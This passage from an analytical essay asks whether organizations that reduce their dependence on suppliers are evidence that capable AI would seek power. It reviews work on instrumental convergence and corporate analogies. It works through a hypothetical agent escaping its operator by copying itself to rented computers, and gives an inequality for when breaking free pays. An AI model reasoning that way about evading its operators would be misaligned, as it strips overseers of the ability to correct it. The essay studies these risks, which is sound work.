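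The result depends on treating every reassignment of rewards as equally relevant. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to give AI systems good rewards rather than arbitrary ones. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that counting reassignments tells us little about how any actual agent will behave. The theorems also cover only optimal agents that can see the full state of a finite world. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, describes a later result by Turner and Tadepalli (2022) that covers many non-optimal decision rules, as long as changing their objectives changes what they pursue.

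### Gallow's biases

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asked a similar question and reached a more skeptical conclusion. Gallow asked whether we can predict what a superintelligent agent will do if we know nothing about its desires and treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. Under this assumption, no outcome is more likely than another to please the agent, and learning how much it wants one thing doesn't help us predict how much it wants anything else.

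If we don't know what an agent wants, we can't predict which of two options it will prefer in a single choice. Gallow proved that each option is equally likely to be the better one, even if one of them brings the agent great wealth. Wealth is useful for many things, but Gallow lets the agent have desires about its own actions as well as their results. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi may not want to take time off to acquire more computers. Similarly, being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, yet few try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

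With three or more options, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Suppose two options each have a certain outcome, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. The coin toss is worth the average of two random values, which will often be middling, so it is less likely to be the best of the three. If the values follow a bell curve, each certain option is best about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%. As the gamble is spread over more outcomes, its chance of being best falls toward 25%, the minimum that Gallow proved for any of three options.

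Gallow also found a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. For example, an agent might have to choose between taking today's prize, which ends the game, and waiting for tomorrow's. If it knows what all five prizes are, today's is the best only a fifth of the time, so it waits the other four fifths. The same reasoning applies to the bicycle firm's contract.

The agent is also often more likely to keep its present desires than to change them, because with new desires it might make choices it would now regret. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its desires. For an organization, preserving a goal can conflict with staying independent, as when OpenAI accepted an exclusive supplier in 2019 to avoid changing its focus.

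Gallow found no general bias toward acquiring resources or surviving. An agent that wants more choices may risk its survival to get them. Suppose it can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Far more of its possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if each plan is equally likely to be the one it prefers, it will probably play. A firm that borrows heavily to expand may be in a similar position, since it will have many more decisions to make if it survives but is more likely to go bankrupt. Resource dependence theory begins with the organization's need to survive, and Gallow's results don't support the theory on this point.

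### Tarsney's partial vindication

Tarsney defends more of the convergence thesis, using a model in which agents care only about final outcomes. In the simplest case, one position lets the agent achieve everything it could achieve from another, and more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with more possibilities, since it can do at least as well there and may do better. Survival roughly fits this case, because a surviving agent can usually get the same outcomes as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and it can also act.

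Some advantages help with every goal. Tarsney shows that if extra money or computing power improves an agent's prospects whatever it wants, an agent with random goals is almost certain to choose the position that offers it, even at a small risk. This result is stronger than showing only a bias toward such positions, and it is directly relevant to organizations because every tactic for reducing dependence requires giving something up.

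Real choices seldom fit these conditions, as Tarsney acknowledges. The bicycle firm gets a discount only if it signs the contract and keeps its freedom only if it does not, so each choice rules out something that the other allows. Nor is there any general way to rank such choices by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. How much each position is worth depends on what the agent wants:

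| What the agent values | Ruling out one outcome | Boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A maker of city bicycles that can use almost any gears is like the agent in the upper row, and mainly needs to avoid a stoppage. A maker of racing bicycles that needs the lightest gears available is like the agent in the lower row. We cannot say which position gives a firm more power, in a sense that would predict its choice, without knowing which kind of firm it is.

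Tarsney's agents also care only about outcomes, whereas a real agent might be averse to seeking power as such. Tarsney suspects that this would weaken the prediction without reversing it, because an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it. But people who train AI systems, like people who write company charters, can make some goals more likely than others.

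### Which result fits which tactic

Turner and colleagues' theorem applies best to diversification. A second supplier gives the firm a choice it would not otherwise have, and if the cost is low, a firm with almost any goal is better off having one. Stockpiling has a similar effect while the stock lasts.

Vertical integration fits Gallow's bias toward leaving less to chance. A firm that owns its gear factory no longer has to guess whether a supplier will deliver. But it has also committed itself to the factory, so buying it may be a mistake if the goal is to keep options open. An organization that uses cooptation also gives up some freedom in return for a more predictable partner, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did when it changed its land policy.

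In an online discussion, Gallow noted that the two biases can conflict over plans to seek power. A choice that leads to more choices begins more possible plans, which makes it more likely to be chosen, but those plans are also less predictable, which makes it less likely. Gallow did not know which effect would be stronger in a given case. The same conflict arises when the bicycle firm decides whether to buy a factory or keep looking for suppliers.

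The tactics all make an outsider less able or less willing to withhold something, but they do not all express a single drive toward autonomy. Turner and colleagues' theorem and Gallow's results do not cover this effect, because their models contain no supplier who might refuse. Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents.

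If both keeping options open and giving them up count as support, almost any decision will seem to confirm the theory. For example, someone could say that OpenAI kept its options open by ending its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, and left less to chance by signing computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A better test would predict which tactic an organization will use. The contract calculation suggests one such prediction. Open options are worth most to a firm that does not yet know what it will need but will be able to recognize it later. A firm that knows exactly what it needs gains little from them and should be readier to buy or build its source of supply. If organizations with very different purposes followed this pattern, that would support the formal argument much more strongly than a list of tactics does.

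### From organizations to more capable agents

Turner and colleagues also give a reason to expect more capable agents to value their options more. In their example, an agent could reach any of five final states, whose values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If it acts at random, it gets 0.5 on average. If it knows how to reach three of the states, it can pick the best of the three and gets 0.75 on average. If it understands its situation fully, it can pick the best of all five and gets about 0.83. Options are worth more to an agent that knows how to use them, so a better planner should be willing to give up more to keep them. However, a better planner might also negotiate a better exclusive contract, which the example leaves out.

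Clark comes closest to applying the idea of external control to AI. If a capable agent regards its goal as settled, any chance that people will override the agent reduces how much of the goal it can expect to achieve. This is true of almost any goal. Suppose the battery agent needs two years to find its materials, and each month there is a 2% chance that its operator cancels the project for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Its chance of finishing is $0.98^{24}$, about 62%. Reducing the monthly risk to 1% would raise its chance of finishing to about 79%.

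According to Clark, the agent might comply with its operator, make itself indispensable, or influence or remove the people who could override it, depending on the drawbacks of each option. Organizations also comply with outsiders, make themselves hard to replace and win influence over the people they depend on. But Clark's argument does not apply to an agent that expects the operator to correct its mistakes. If the operator would cancel the project only when the search was going wrong, canceling it might help the agent achieve its goal.

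Dependence also gives outsiders a way to influence an agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, considers corporations run by AI agents. Paying damages for harm would use up resources that such a corporation could put toward its goals, so it has a reason to take precautions. The argument relies on instrumental convergence, but it treats the desire for resources as a means of controlling the agent. It closely resembles Pfeffer and Salancik's explanation of why organizations comply with outside demands.

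Some writers expect advanced AI to go much further than any company has. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book warning about superintelligence, describes an AI that builds factories it fully controls and defends them so well that people could not shut them down. Such an AI would be vertically integrated and would not have to answer to any supplier, lender or government. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, points out that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily. If takeover would be harder than that, an AI has to weigh what it might gain against what it might lose.

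Tarsney similarly finds that absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position whatever an agent's goals are, and that nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. The convergence thesis therefore predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining such power, and much less about agents with strong rivals, as Bostrom also acknowledged. Organizations have strong rivals, so if they pursue autonomy for the reason the thesis gives, they do so even though that reason is fairly weak for them. An agent with fewer rivals would have a stronger reason. But organizations might instead pursue autonomy for a reason that an AI would not share, such as their managers' wish for security.

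Even an agent with a strong reason to seek power will do so only if it considers the option and finds it acceptable. According to the online essay *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, circumstances determine which plans would work, but how the AI generates and rejects plans determines which one it chooses. An honest system might discard an effective but dangerous plan and keep looking for a safe one. Drawing conclusions about AI from organizations therefore assumes that the two face similar constraints and also choose plans in similar ways.

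## The case that organizations count against the AI argument

Large companies pursue goals and can do far more than any individual, and some have grown very powerful, but none has taken control of humanity. If organizations are similar enough to AI agents to count as evidence about them, this fact counts too. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used it to object to the usual argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad.

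### Corporations in place of AI

Grace summarizes the usual argument in three premises:

1. Superhuman AI systems would probably pursue goals, because systems that do so are useful and because training may produce them by accident.
2. Those goals would probably be disastrous for people. Most goals give an agent some reason to control everything, and nobody knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals they intend.
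3. Systems with such goals could take control from humans, either suddenly, with some very powerful technology, or gradually, by accumulating resources.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. In her version, corporations pursue goals because doing so is profitable. A corporation that cares only about revenue might serve its owners well until it has enough influence to damage society, and it is hard to give it exactly the right goals. It can also draw on far more intelligence than any individual has, so it should gradually gain more of the world's resources. Some of the original reasons, such as the one about training, don't apply to corporations, but she doesn't think much depends on them.

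This reasoning implies that corporations will probably destroy humanity or take it over, which hardly anyone believes. Corporations do seek power and cause real problems, but Grace thinks people and other organizations can more or less keep those problems under control. If the reasoning is wrong about corporations, something must be missing from the argument about AI.

Grace considers three possible reasons why corporations are safe: they consist of people, who can rein them in; they are not smart enough; or they are not coherent enough, meaning that they do not consistently pursue any one thing. She doesn't rule out any of these, but she wants defenders of the AI argument to include the right one in their premises, which would give them more to prove. If incoherence is what makes corporations safe, for example, defenders need to show that AI systems will be much more coherent than corporations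 are.

Grace doubts that we can take this for granted. An AI system might usually bring about some result without seizing every opportunity to do so. She imagines one that tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts like a good executive, but it never looks for ways to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers didn't build it to do that. The bicycle firm's managers similarly compare prices and may visit a second gear factory, but they don't consider every possible way of getting gears, which would include theft.

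Her conclusion is moderate. She thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern and sees no good case that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

### What the replies leave standing

Defenders of the AI argument have replied that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Walmart employs about two million people, roughly one in 4,000 worldwide. Those employees want different things, and coordinating them gets harder as the company grows. Developers, by contrast, can keep making AI systems more capable, and copies of one system might coordinate more easily than people do.

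This is a good reply because it adds the kind of condition Grace asked for. It also narrows the AI argument, since the danger now comes only from systems that could overpower everyone else. Weaker systems would be in much the same position as companies. The capability required may also rise over time because, as Grace points out, AI agents would be competing with people who have the best available tools, including other AI systems.

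A rough calculation shows how much the record of corporations should then change our minds. Take three hypotheses about agents whose goals differ from ours:

- They escape human control once they are more capable than an individual.
- They escape only once they can overpower everyone else.
- They don't escape at all.

Suppose each hypothesis starts with a probability of one third. The record of corporations more or less rules out the first, but the other two both predict it, so each of those now has a probability of one half. The probability that a sufficiently capable AI would escape therefore falls from two thirds to one half. Corporations do count against the AI argument, but only by eliminating its crudest version, and they make the version with a threshold more probable.

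Another reply is that Grace chose the wrong organizations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation, and if the most capable AI systems are the most dangerous, we should compare them with the most capable organizations. Governments have built large nuclear arsenals and have apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power over their own people, with disastrous results.

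Governments are also part of the reason that corporations behave as well as they do. No government would let a company keep its own nuclear weapons, and a government would probably restrain any company that threatened to become a rival. The record of corporations therefore mostly shows how agents behave when something stronger can restrain them. That is encouraging if people can keep AI systems in the same position, but it is little evidence of how an AI system would behave if nobody were strong enough to restrain it.

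Still, no government has ever ruled everyone, and none has lasted forever. Including governments makes the record of organizations look much worse, but it doesn't show that capable agents end up in permanent control. Grace's logical point also holds, because a defender of the AI argument still has to say what makes AI more dangerous than a government.

### From useful to catastrophic

The record alone can't tell us whether companies have refrained from taking over the world because they couldn't do it or because they didn't want to. Thorstad concentrates on what agents want. He finds that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together three claims, which we can also make about the bicycle firm:

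| Thorstad's name for the claim | About AI agents | About the bicycle firm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realization | Power would help agents achieve many different goals | A second gear supplier would help the firm, whatever its plans |
| Goal Pursuit | Many intelligent agents would probably pursue power | The firm will probably look for a second supplier |
| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Many would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity | The firm will try to control everyone who could refuse it anything |

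In his definition of instrumental convergence, Bostrom makes the first claim and infers the second from it. Thorstad objects that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim is even harder to infer. Nearly everyone wants to be paid, but few people would do serious harm for money, and hardly anyone seeks power over the whole world.

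Evidence that organizations reduce their dependence shows at most that they pursue autonomy as well as benefit from it. A firm that finds another supplier has usually paid a moderate price and left its old supplier in business. OpenAI spent years reducing its dependence on Microsoft for computing, while making large commitments to Microsoft. Nothing in that history suggests that OpenAI would have tried to put Microsoft out of business if it could.

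Even the second claim gets only limited support from the theory itself. In *Resource Dependence Theory: How Well Does It Explain Behavior of Organizations?*, Nienhüser (2008) concludes that studies support the theory well on the whole. But he finds that Pfeffer and Salancik list many ways to respond to outside demands without systematically explaining when an organization will comply and when it will resist. Because of that gap, the theory can support the claim that organizations often pursue autonomy, but it is less useful for predicting what a particular organization will do.

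But some of the danger from AI doesn't depend on the third claim. An escape like that of the battery agent, which copies itself elsewhere, can be serious even if the agent doesn't want to dominate anyone. Many escaped systems might together leave people with much less control than they have now, even if no single system wanted that. Thorstad's distinction limits what we can conclude from the evidence about organizations, but it doesn't show that anything short of the third claim is harmless.

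Thorstad also considers whether poorly specified goals would lead an AI to behave catastrophically. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning it had goals people would not want it to have, but it would hardly be a threat. To be a threat, it would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that this outweighed the harm. He doubts that training would produce such extreme errors in systems that understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task, much as a company's code of ethics is weak evidence of how its sales staff behave.

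### Dreamland and the counting of goals

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem does not fill the gap. They concluded from it that most reward functions would lead an agent to avoid being shut down, but he replies that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales also has a reason to stay switched on. He also finds little support in the theorem for their conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Preserving options might even be a reason to leave people alone, because getting rid of them would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

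Thorstad also questions how the theorem counts options. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave.

Suppose an agent has one state available if it shuts down and three if it stays on. As with the exclusive contract and the three open choices, staying on is better 75% of the time. Now replace shutdown with a Dreamland of 97 states. The best of the 100 states is in Dreamland 97% of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose Dreamland over staying on.

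If we accept this result, designers could easily solve the problem by giving AI systems a Dreamland to retire to. The more natural response is that a sensible agent would see that one sheep is much like another. All 97 states would then have the same value, and Dreamland would be the best choice only 25% of the time, just as shutdown was. But this would mean that the number of states isn't what matters. Similarly, an exclusive contract that offers the bicycle firm the same gear in 97 colors gives it no more freedom than three different gear makers would, unless the firm cares about color.

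A defender can still say that agents are likely to care about more differences in the world outside than in shutdown. That seems plausible, but it is an assumption about what agents care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need so few such assumptions.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that counting possible goals doesn't show which goals an agent has. In one of his examples, an agent values shutdown most among eight states. The theorem shuffles the eight values among the states, and shutdown keeps the highest value in only one-eighth of the shuffles. But the agent acts on the values it has, and the shuffled versions matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them.

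Thorstad compares this with meeting an old lady who needs help crossing the street. He could help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and he values helping most. Of the 24 ways to reassign the values he places on these four options, 18 would make a crime his favorite. With nine possible crimes instead of three, the share would rise from 75% to 90%, but the lady would be in no more danger, because his values came from his upbringing, not from a random draw. He thinks imperfect training could likewise make a capable AI prefer shutdown to disempowering humanity, however many worse preferences are possible.

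This objection also weakens the positive case from organizations. The Tennessee Valley Authority, venture-backed start-ups and OpenAI have quite different purposes, but somebody thought each was worth paying for. Such purposes are a tiny and unusual part of the range of possible goals. If organizations with these purposes tend to seek autonomy, that shows autonomy is useful for the kinds of things people fund. We would need a further argument to extend this to whatever goals an AI might acquire in training.

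Tarsney, who defends part of the convergence thesis, agrees that he has not shown that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. But he thinks precise probabilities don't matter much, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. He is right about the stakes, but that leaves open whether the probability is anywhere near 50%. The probability depends on how well training works, which neither theorems about random goals nor studies of companies can establish.

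### Dependence exchanged for dependence

Even an agent that wants to escape outside control may just end up depending on a different outsider, as organizations often do. In *Resource Dependence Theory Part II, Managing Dependence on External Organizations*, Jaquette notes that an organization that switches from wool to cotton changes which suppliers it depends on. Using both would make it less reliant on either group, but it would still depend on fiber suppliers.

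The new suppliers may also change what the organization does. Jaquette imagines a university that depends on federal research grants and then loses them. It turns to private donors and to out-of-state students, who pay higher fees. The scientists who brought in the grants lose influence, while fundraisers, recruiters and the football program gain it. The university survives, but its new funders and the staff who deal with them now have more say over its mission.

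Start-ups face a harsher version of this. Wry and colleagues describe a 2008 study of start-ups that took money from established corporations, which they call a "Faustian bargain". The money eased the start-ups' shortage of capital but gave the investors a chance to steal their ideas. Davis and Cobb mention a large real estate company in Michigan that faced an unwanted takeover bid from a rival in another state. It persuaded the state legislature to block the bid by law, supposedly to save local jobs, but it presumably had to be more careful afterward about cutting those jobs.

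Nienhüser explains that an organization that gives in to outsiders invites more demands, because outsiders judge their chances of influencing it by how earlier attempts turned out.

These writers' point can be extended to AI, though they were not discussing it. Suppose the battery agent escapes its operator by renting computers elsewhere. It now depends on another cloud company, which can cut it off and must be paid. To get the money, it needs customers or people to steal from, and either group may cause it trouble. Buying its own computers would make it dependent on chipmakers, an electricity supplier and someone to repair the machines. If every escape works like this, an agent might never reach a point where nobody could stop it.

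But an organization that seems merely to have swapped one dependence for several may have gained a lot of freedom. Suppose the bicycle firm's dependence on its only gear maker is 8 on the arbitrary scale used earlier. The firm then finds a second gear maker and borrows from a bank to redesign its frames, so that its dependence is 3 on each gear maker and 2 on the bank. The total is still 8, but nobody now has enough power to dictate to the firm unless all three act together.

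The new supplier might also have no reason to refuse to serve the agent. The battery agent's operator has a reason to watch what the agent does, but a cloud company with thousands of customers might not know that it was running the agent. The agent would need computers as much as before, but the person best placed to correct it would have lost control. The argument from exchanged dependence therefore gives some reason to doubt that an AI could become fully independent, but much less reason to think that its operator would remain in charge.

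### Why limits on weak agents may not bind strong ones

Defenders of the AI argument can accept nearly all the evidence of restraint from companies and still expect very capable AI to behave differently. The bicycle firm leaves the gear factory alone because an attempt to seize it would almost certainly fail. That reason wouldn't apply to an agent that would almost certainly succeed. Such an agent might also be able to end the chain of dependence, like the imagined AI that builds and defends its own factories.

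Tarsney allows that near-absolute power may not tempt agents that already expect to do very well without it, or that would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Among strong rivals, that sacrifice can include other things an agent may want, such as a quiet life. Grace makes a similar point about her own goals. Ruling the universe would probably help her find romance, but it would be such an inefficient way to do so that the idea is laughable. She accepts that taking over would be easier for an AI than for her, but asks whether it would be so much easier that it became the best plan.

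We can combine these points with Thorstad's in one inequality, though none of the three writes it down. Let $p$ be the agent's chance of success if it tries to break free, $w$ the value it places on success, and $v$ the value it expects if it accepts its present position. If failure is worth 0 and the best possible result is worth 1, the agent should try only if:

$pw > v$

In the earlier example, the battery agent had about a 62% chance of finishing its search under an operator who might cancel the project. If the agent cares only about finishing and a successful escape would guarantee it, then $v$ is 0.62 and $w$ is 1, so the agent should try to escape only if its chance of success is above 62%. With the more reliable operator, it would need a chance above 79%. If the agent also cared about the harm its escape would cause, enough to lower $w$ to 0.5, it should stay even if it were certain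 to succeed, as in Thorstad's bank robbery.

We can learn very little about $w$ from the record of companies. A firm with one chance in a thousand of overpowering everyone who could restrain it should leave them alone whenever its ordinary prospects are worth more than 0.001. Almost any firm's prospects are worth more than that, whether its managers are scrupulous or ruthless, so we can't infer from a firm's restraint how it would behave with better odds. Grace's corporations are good evidence that agents with strong rivals can be restrained, but poor evidence about agents without rivals, which are the main concern of the AI argument.

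The defenders still have to explain how an AI would get from one position to the other. Grace doubts that an AI could do it just by being smarter than any individual, because most human power comes from shared knowledge and cooperation. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and adding one extraordinary scientist did not cut that to a few hours. An AI system could gain power more slowly by earning money, as companies do. But a company can own property and reinvest its profits, while an AI system's earnings may go to its owner. If they do, the system is worse placed than a company to build up power this way, unless people give it control of the money or it finds a way to take it.

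## The case that organizations are too unlike AI to tell us much

The right to own property is only one of many differences between companies and AI systems. If there are enough differences, organizations may be no guide to AI, whether or not they seek independence. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an undated article from a website about AI safety, lists many of them. It responds to people who liken corporations to superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The article doesn't discuss resource dependence, but many of the differences it lists affect how likely an agent is to try to escape outside control, or to succeed.

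### What a company adds to its people

Companies far outperform individuals at work that many people can share. According to Arbital, Boeing's best airliner is probably far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a tournament of the board game Go in 2010, its other employees could not have made its strongest player much better, and the world champion would have won. Garry Kasparov likewise won a chess game against a large team that chose its moves together over the internet.

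Arbital describes corporate strategy as more like Go than like aircraft design. Companies usually plan worse than their smartest employee could, and often worse than their chief executive could. Reducing dependence is largely a matter of strategy, so a thousand employees may be no better than one good manager at deciding whether the bicycle firm should buy its gear maker.

Nor can a company think faster than its people do. Say that finding a new gear supplier takes 1,000 hours of work. People can share 900 of those hours, but the other 100 consist of steps that each depend on the one before. With $n$ workers who each think $s$ times as fast as a person, the search takes:

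$T = \frac{100 + 900/n}{s}$ hours

A hundred people need 109 hours, and no number of people can finish in less than 100. A hundred copies of an AI that thinks ten times as fast as a person need about 11 hours. Thinking faster helps less if most of the time is spent waiting for sample gears to arrive in the post.

An AI's speed could also weaken the kind of competition that keeps companies in check. Arbital gives the example of two AI projects, one two months behind the other. If the leading system starts to think a thousand times as fast as people, its two-month lead gives it more than 160 years of thinking time. The system might also improve its own algorithms, whereas a company can't redesign its employees' brains.

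### Mistakes that outsiders can see

An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to you, if you can't think of a better way for it to reach its goals. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* gives the example of a good chess program, whose moves an ordinary player should assume are better than they look. Nobody should assume the same of a company's decisions. A company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive, because investors had known for years that the company was making a mistake and had no way to correct it.

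If an efficient agent kept a single supplier, we could conclude that this was the best choice for its goals, but when the bicycle firm keeps one, its managers may not have thought about the alternatives. Wry and colleagues note that Pfeffer and Salancik expected such oversights, because managers tend to interpret their surroundings in ways that fit their training and past experience. The many companies that remain dependent on others are therefore weaker evidence against the argument that capable AI would seek power than they seem.

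A commenter on the Arbital article doubted that efficiency matters much to the comparison, because few arguments about AI require a system that is better than people in every way, and the safety problem does not suddenly change when a system reaches that level. The commenter thought an idealized corporation was a better picture for reasoning about AI than an idealized human, though neither was very good. The commenter seems to be right on the narrow question of dependence, since neither a firm nor an AI has to be a flawless planner to see that a second supplier would be useful.

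### Convergence some of the time

Arbital finds that corporations pursue the usual instrumental goals only some of the time. They sometimes act as if they wanted to survive, but at other times they act as if their executives were too lazy to respond to a competitor. There are also limits to what employees will do to keep their employer in business.

This is partly because outsiders can put pressure on the people inside an organization. An executive may turn down a profitable plan for fear of personal liability. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who arranged it would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to shareholders. Even tobacco companies, which have done great harm to outsiders, consist of people who would object to a plan that killed them too. Arbital contrasts these companies with a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make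 as many paperclips as possible and which has no members who could object.

Human members are a limited safeguard, though. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) points out that everyone at Facebook knows people value time with friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Employees are more likely to stop a company from committing murder than from doing something legal, profitable and mildly harmful. Most ways of reducing dependence are legal and not especially harmful, so employees' consciences rarely prevent them.

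### What it means for a coalition to seek autonomy

Resource dependence theory itself raises a problem for the comparison. Pfeffer and Salancik held that an organization is a shifting set of coalitions with no goals of its own. If they are right, it is not obvious who or what is seeking autonomy when an organization seeks it.

Jaquette explains that the people in a coalition don't have to want the same things, as long as each gets enough out of it to take part. Groups look for allies and offer them something in return for support. The dominant coalition consists of every group whose interests the organization must consider when it makes a decision, and it may include outsiders. Ouchi (1980) similarly wrote in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* that the basic problem of cooperation is that people's goals only partly overlap.

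"The organization seeks autonomy" could be shorthand for what its managers want. Davis and Cobb write that "those running the organization" want it to survive and want more autonomy for themselves. If that is all it means, the evidence is about people in authority, and we would need another reason to expect the same of an AI.

It could also mean that groups with different aims, such as the university's physicists and football coaches, all support autonomy. This would be closer to instrumental convergence, with the groups in place of the agents. But the coalition view also implies that some groups should want the organization to remain dependent. At the University of Nebraska Omaha, according to Jaquette, the local business community was the largest source of funds, and the business school's faculty had a lot of influence because they had the best relationship with it. If the university found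 other funds, it would gain autonomy and the business faculty would lose influence. So the people best placed to reduce a dependence may have the most to lose from reducing it. An AI with a single goal would have no faction that benefits from keeping it dependent.

A third possibility, which List (2021) defends in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, is that the organization is an agent in its own right. He defines an agent as something that acts on its surroundings to pursue its goals in light of its beliefs about how things are. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by treating them as agents. List argues that if no other explanation works as well, we have a provisional reason to accept that these agents are real. Disagreement among an organization's members doesn't rule this out.

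List also cites formal results showing that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. Suppose the bicycle firm has three managers and a rule that it must build a gear factory if a majority answers yes to each of three questions:

| | Might our supplier fail us? | Can we afford a factory? | Could we make good gears? | Should we build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
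| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rule |

The firm builds the factory although all three managers oppose it. Its move toward independence comes from its beliefs and its decision rule, not from any manager's wish for security. If many organizations reduced their dependence this way, they would be much better evidence about AI than organizations that merely do what their managers want. In practice the managers would probably change the rule, so such clear cases must be rare.

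List calls group agents a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronics. But he also points out that a group can't act unless some of its members do, while an AI system may need little or no human input once it is running. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) also treat a corporation's human members as important when they object to an analogy between corporate and AI responsibility. Both arguments are about who is to blame for harm, but human members also matter for control, because a company's employees can refuse to carry out a plan.

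### Which way each difference points

A difference between organizations and AI could make AI more or less likely to reduce its dependence on others, or have no clear effect. No published work appears to sort the differences this way, so the last column below is inferred from the arguments above.

| Difference | Organizations | AI agents | Dependence reduction in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Think no faster than their members | Could think much faster than people | More likely: others have less time to respond |
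| Copying | Cannot duplicate their staff | Could run many copies, given enough computers | More likely: extra computers are more useful, and a copy could survive a shutdown |
| Internal agreement | Members want different things | Might pursue one goal consistently | Unclear: agreement helps with any policy, including obedience |
| Human members with consciences and legal liability | Members can refuse, or may fear prosecution | Have no such members, though training might instill scruples | More likely by harmful means, unclear by ordinary ones |
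| Legal right to own property | Can own supplies and enforce contracts | Generally cannot | Less likely by lawful means |
| Reliance on an operator for computing power | Usually have some choice of suppliers | May have a single operator that controls every machine they use | Unclear: more reason to escape, but less ability |

Copying matters partly because it makes computing power so useful. A company that doubles its budget can't hire a second copy of its best engineer, but an AI with twice the computers might run twice as many copies of itself. Arbital assumes that the copies would cooperate perfectly, which is less certain if they have different tasks. Copying could also give an AI less reason to avoid being switched off, because it loses less if its operator keeps a copy and will restart it later.

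The effect of single-mindedness depends on the goal. A single-minded AI would have no internal faction defending its dependence on others, as a business faculty might defend dependence on a donor. But if it was single-minded about following instructions, it would be easier to control than any company. Grace also questions whether developers will want very single-minded systems. Employers often prefer workers who predictably follow rules over those who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways, and people who buy AI systems may feel the same.

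AI's lack of property rights is the clearest reason to expect less of this behavior from it. Stockpiling and vertical integration both involve owning things, and adding a second supplier usually requires a contract. *Tool or Colleague?* reports that the legal scholar Lawrence Solum considered corporations as a model for AI's legal status but rejected the idea because corporations still seemed to him to need the rights and property of human beings. Grace describes a possible future in which AI systems gain little power because they own nothing, earn nothing and are widely distrusted. The remaining danger in her example is that the systems are very persuasive, so people might hand power to them. A corporation run by AI agents might also get around the lack of property rights.

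The battery agent shows why reliance on an operator is hard to classify. The agent depends so heavily on its operator that it has more reason than almost any firm to look for an alternative, but the operator can watch what the agent does on the rented computers and stop it before it finds one.

Some rows matter more than others, so we can't just count them. An AI that could copy itself onto unmonitored computers would need property rights much less. If its operator monitored every machine, thinking quickly might not help it.

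### How much a difference should count

Grace demands that defenders of the AI argument state such differences as premises, and this demand applies to every row of the table. For example, if corporations are safe because their members have consciences, the argument needs the premise that AI systems will have nothing that serves the same function. That premise might be false, and researchers can study AI systems for evidence about it.

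Someone who thinks the comparison is worthless can accept all this, since they never relied on companies as evidence. But if companies are too different from AI for their restraint to reassure us, then their efforts to stop depending on a supplier shouldn't alarm us much either, unless the differences affect one kind of evidence more than the other.

People both underestimate and overestimate how much differences of degree matter. *Harmless supernova fallacy* (Yudkowsky, 2017) criticizes arguments that would make even an exploding star seem manageable. A supernova and a stove are both hot, but a fireproof suit that protects you from a stove is useless against a supernova. Arbital makes the same criticism of the claim that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations. Slate Star Codex criticizes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang for a related argument that used the resemblance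 between superintelligent AI and capitalism to dismiss fears about AI. Fusion power plants would resemble stars in many ways, but nobody concludes from this that we will never build one. The opposite mistake is to assume that a large difference makes the evidence worthless. You can learn from a stove that hot things burn, though not how far away from a supernova you would need to be.

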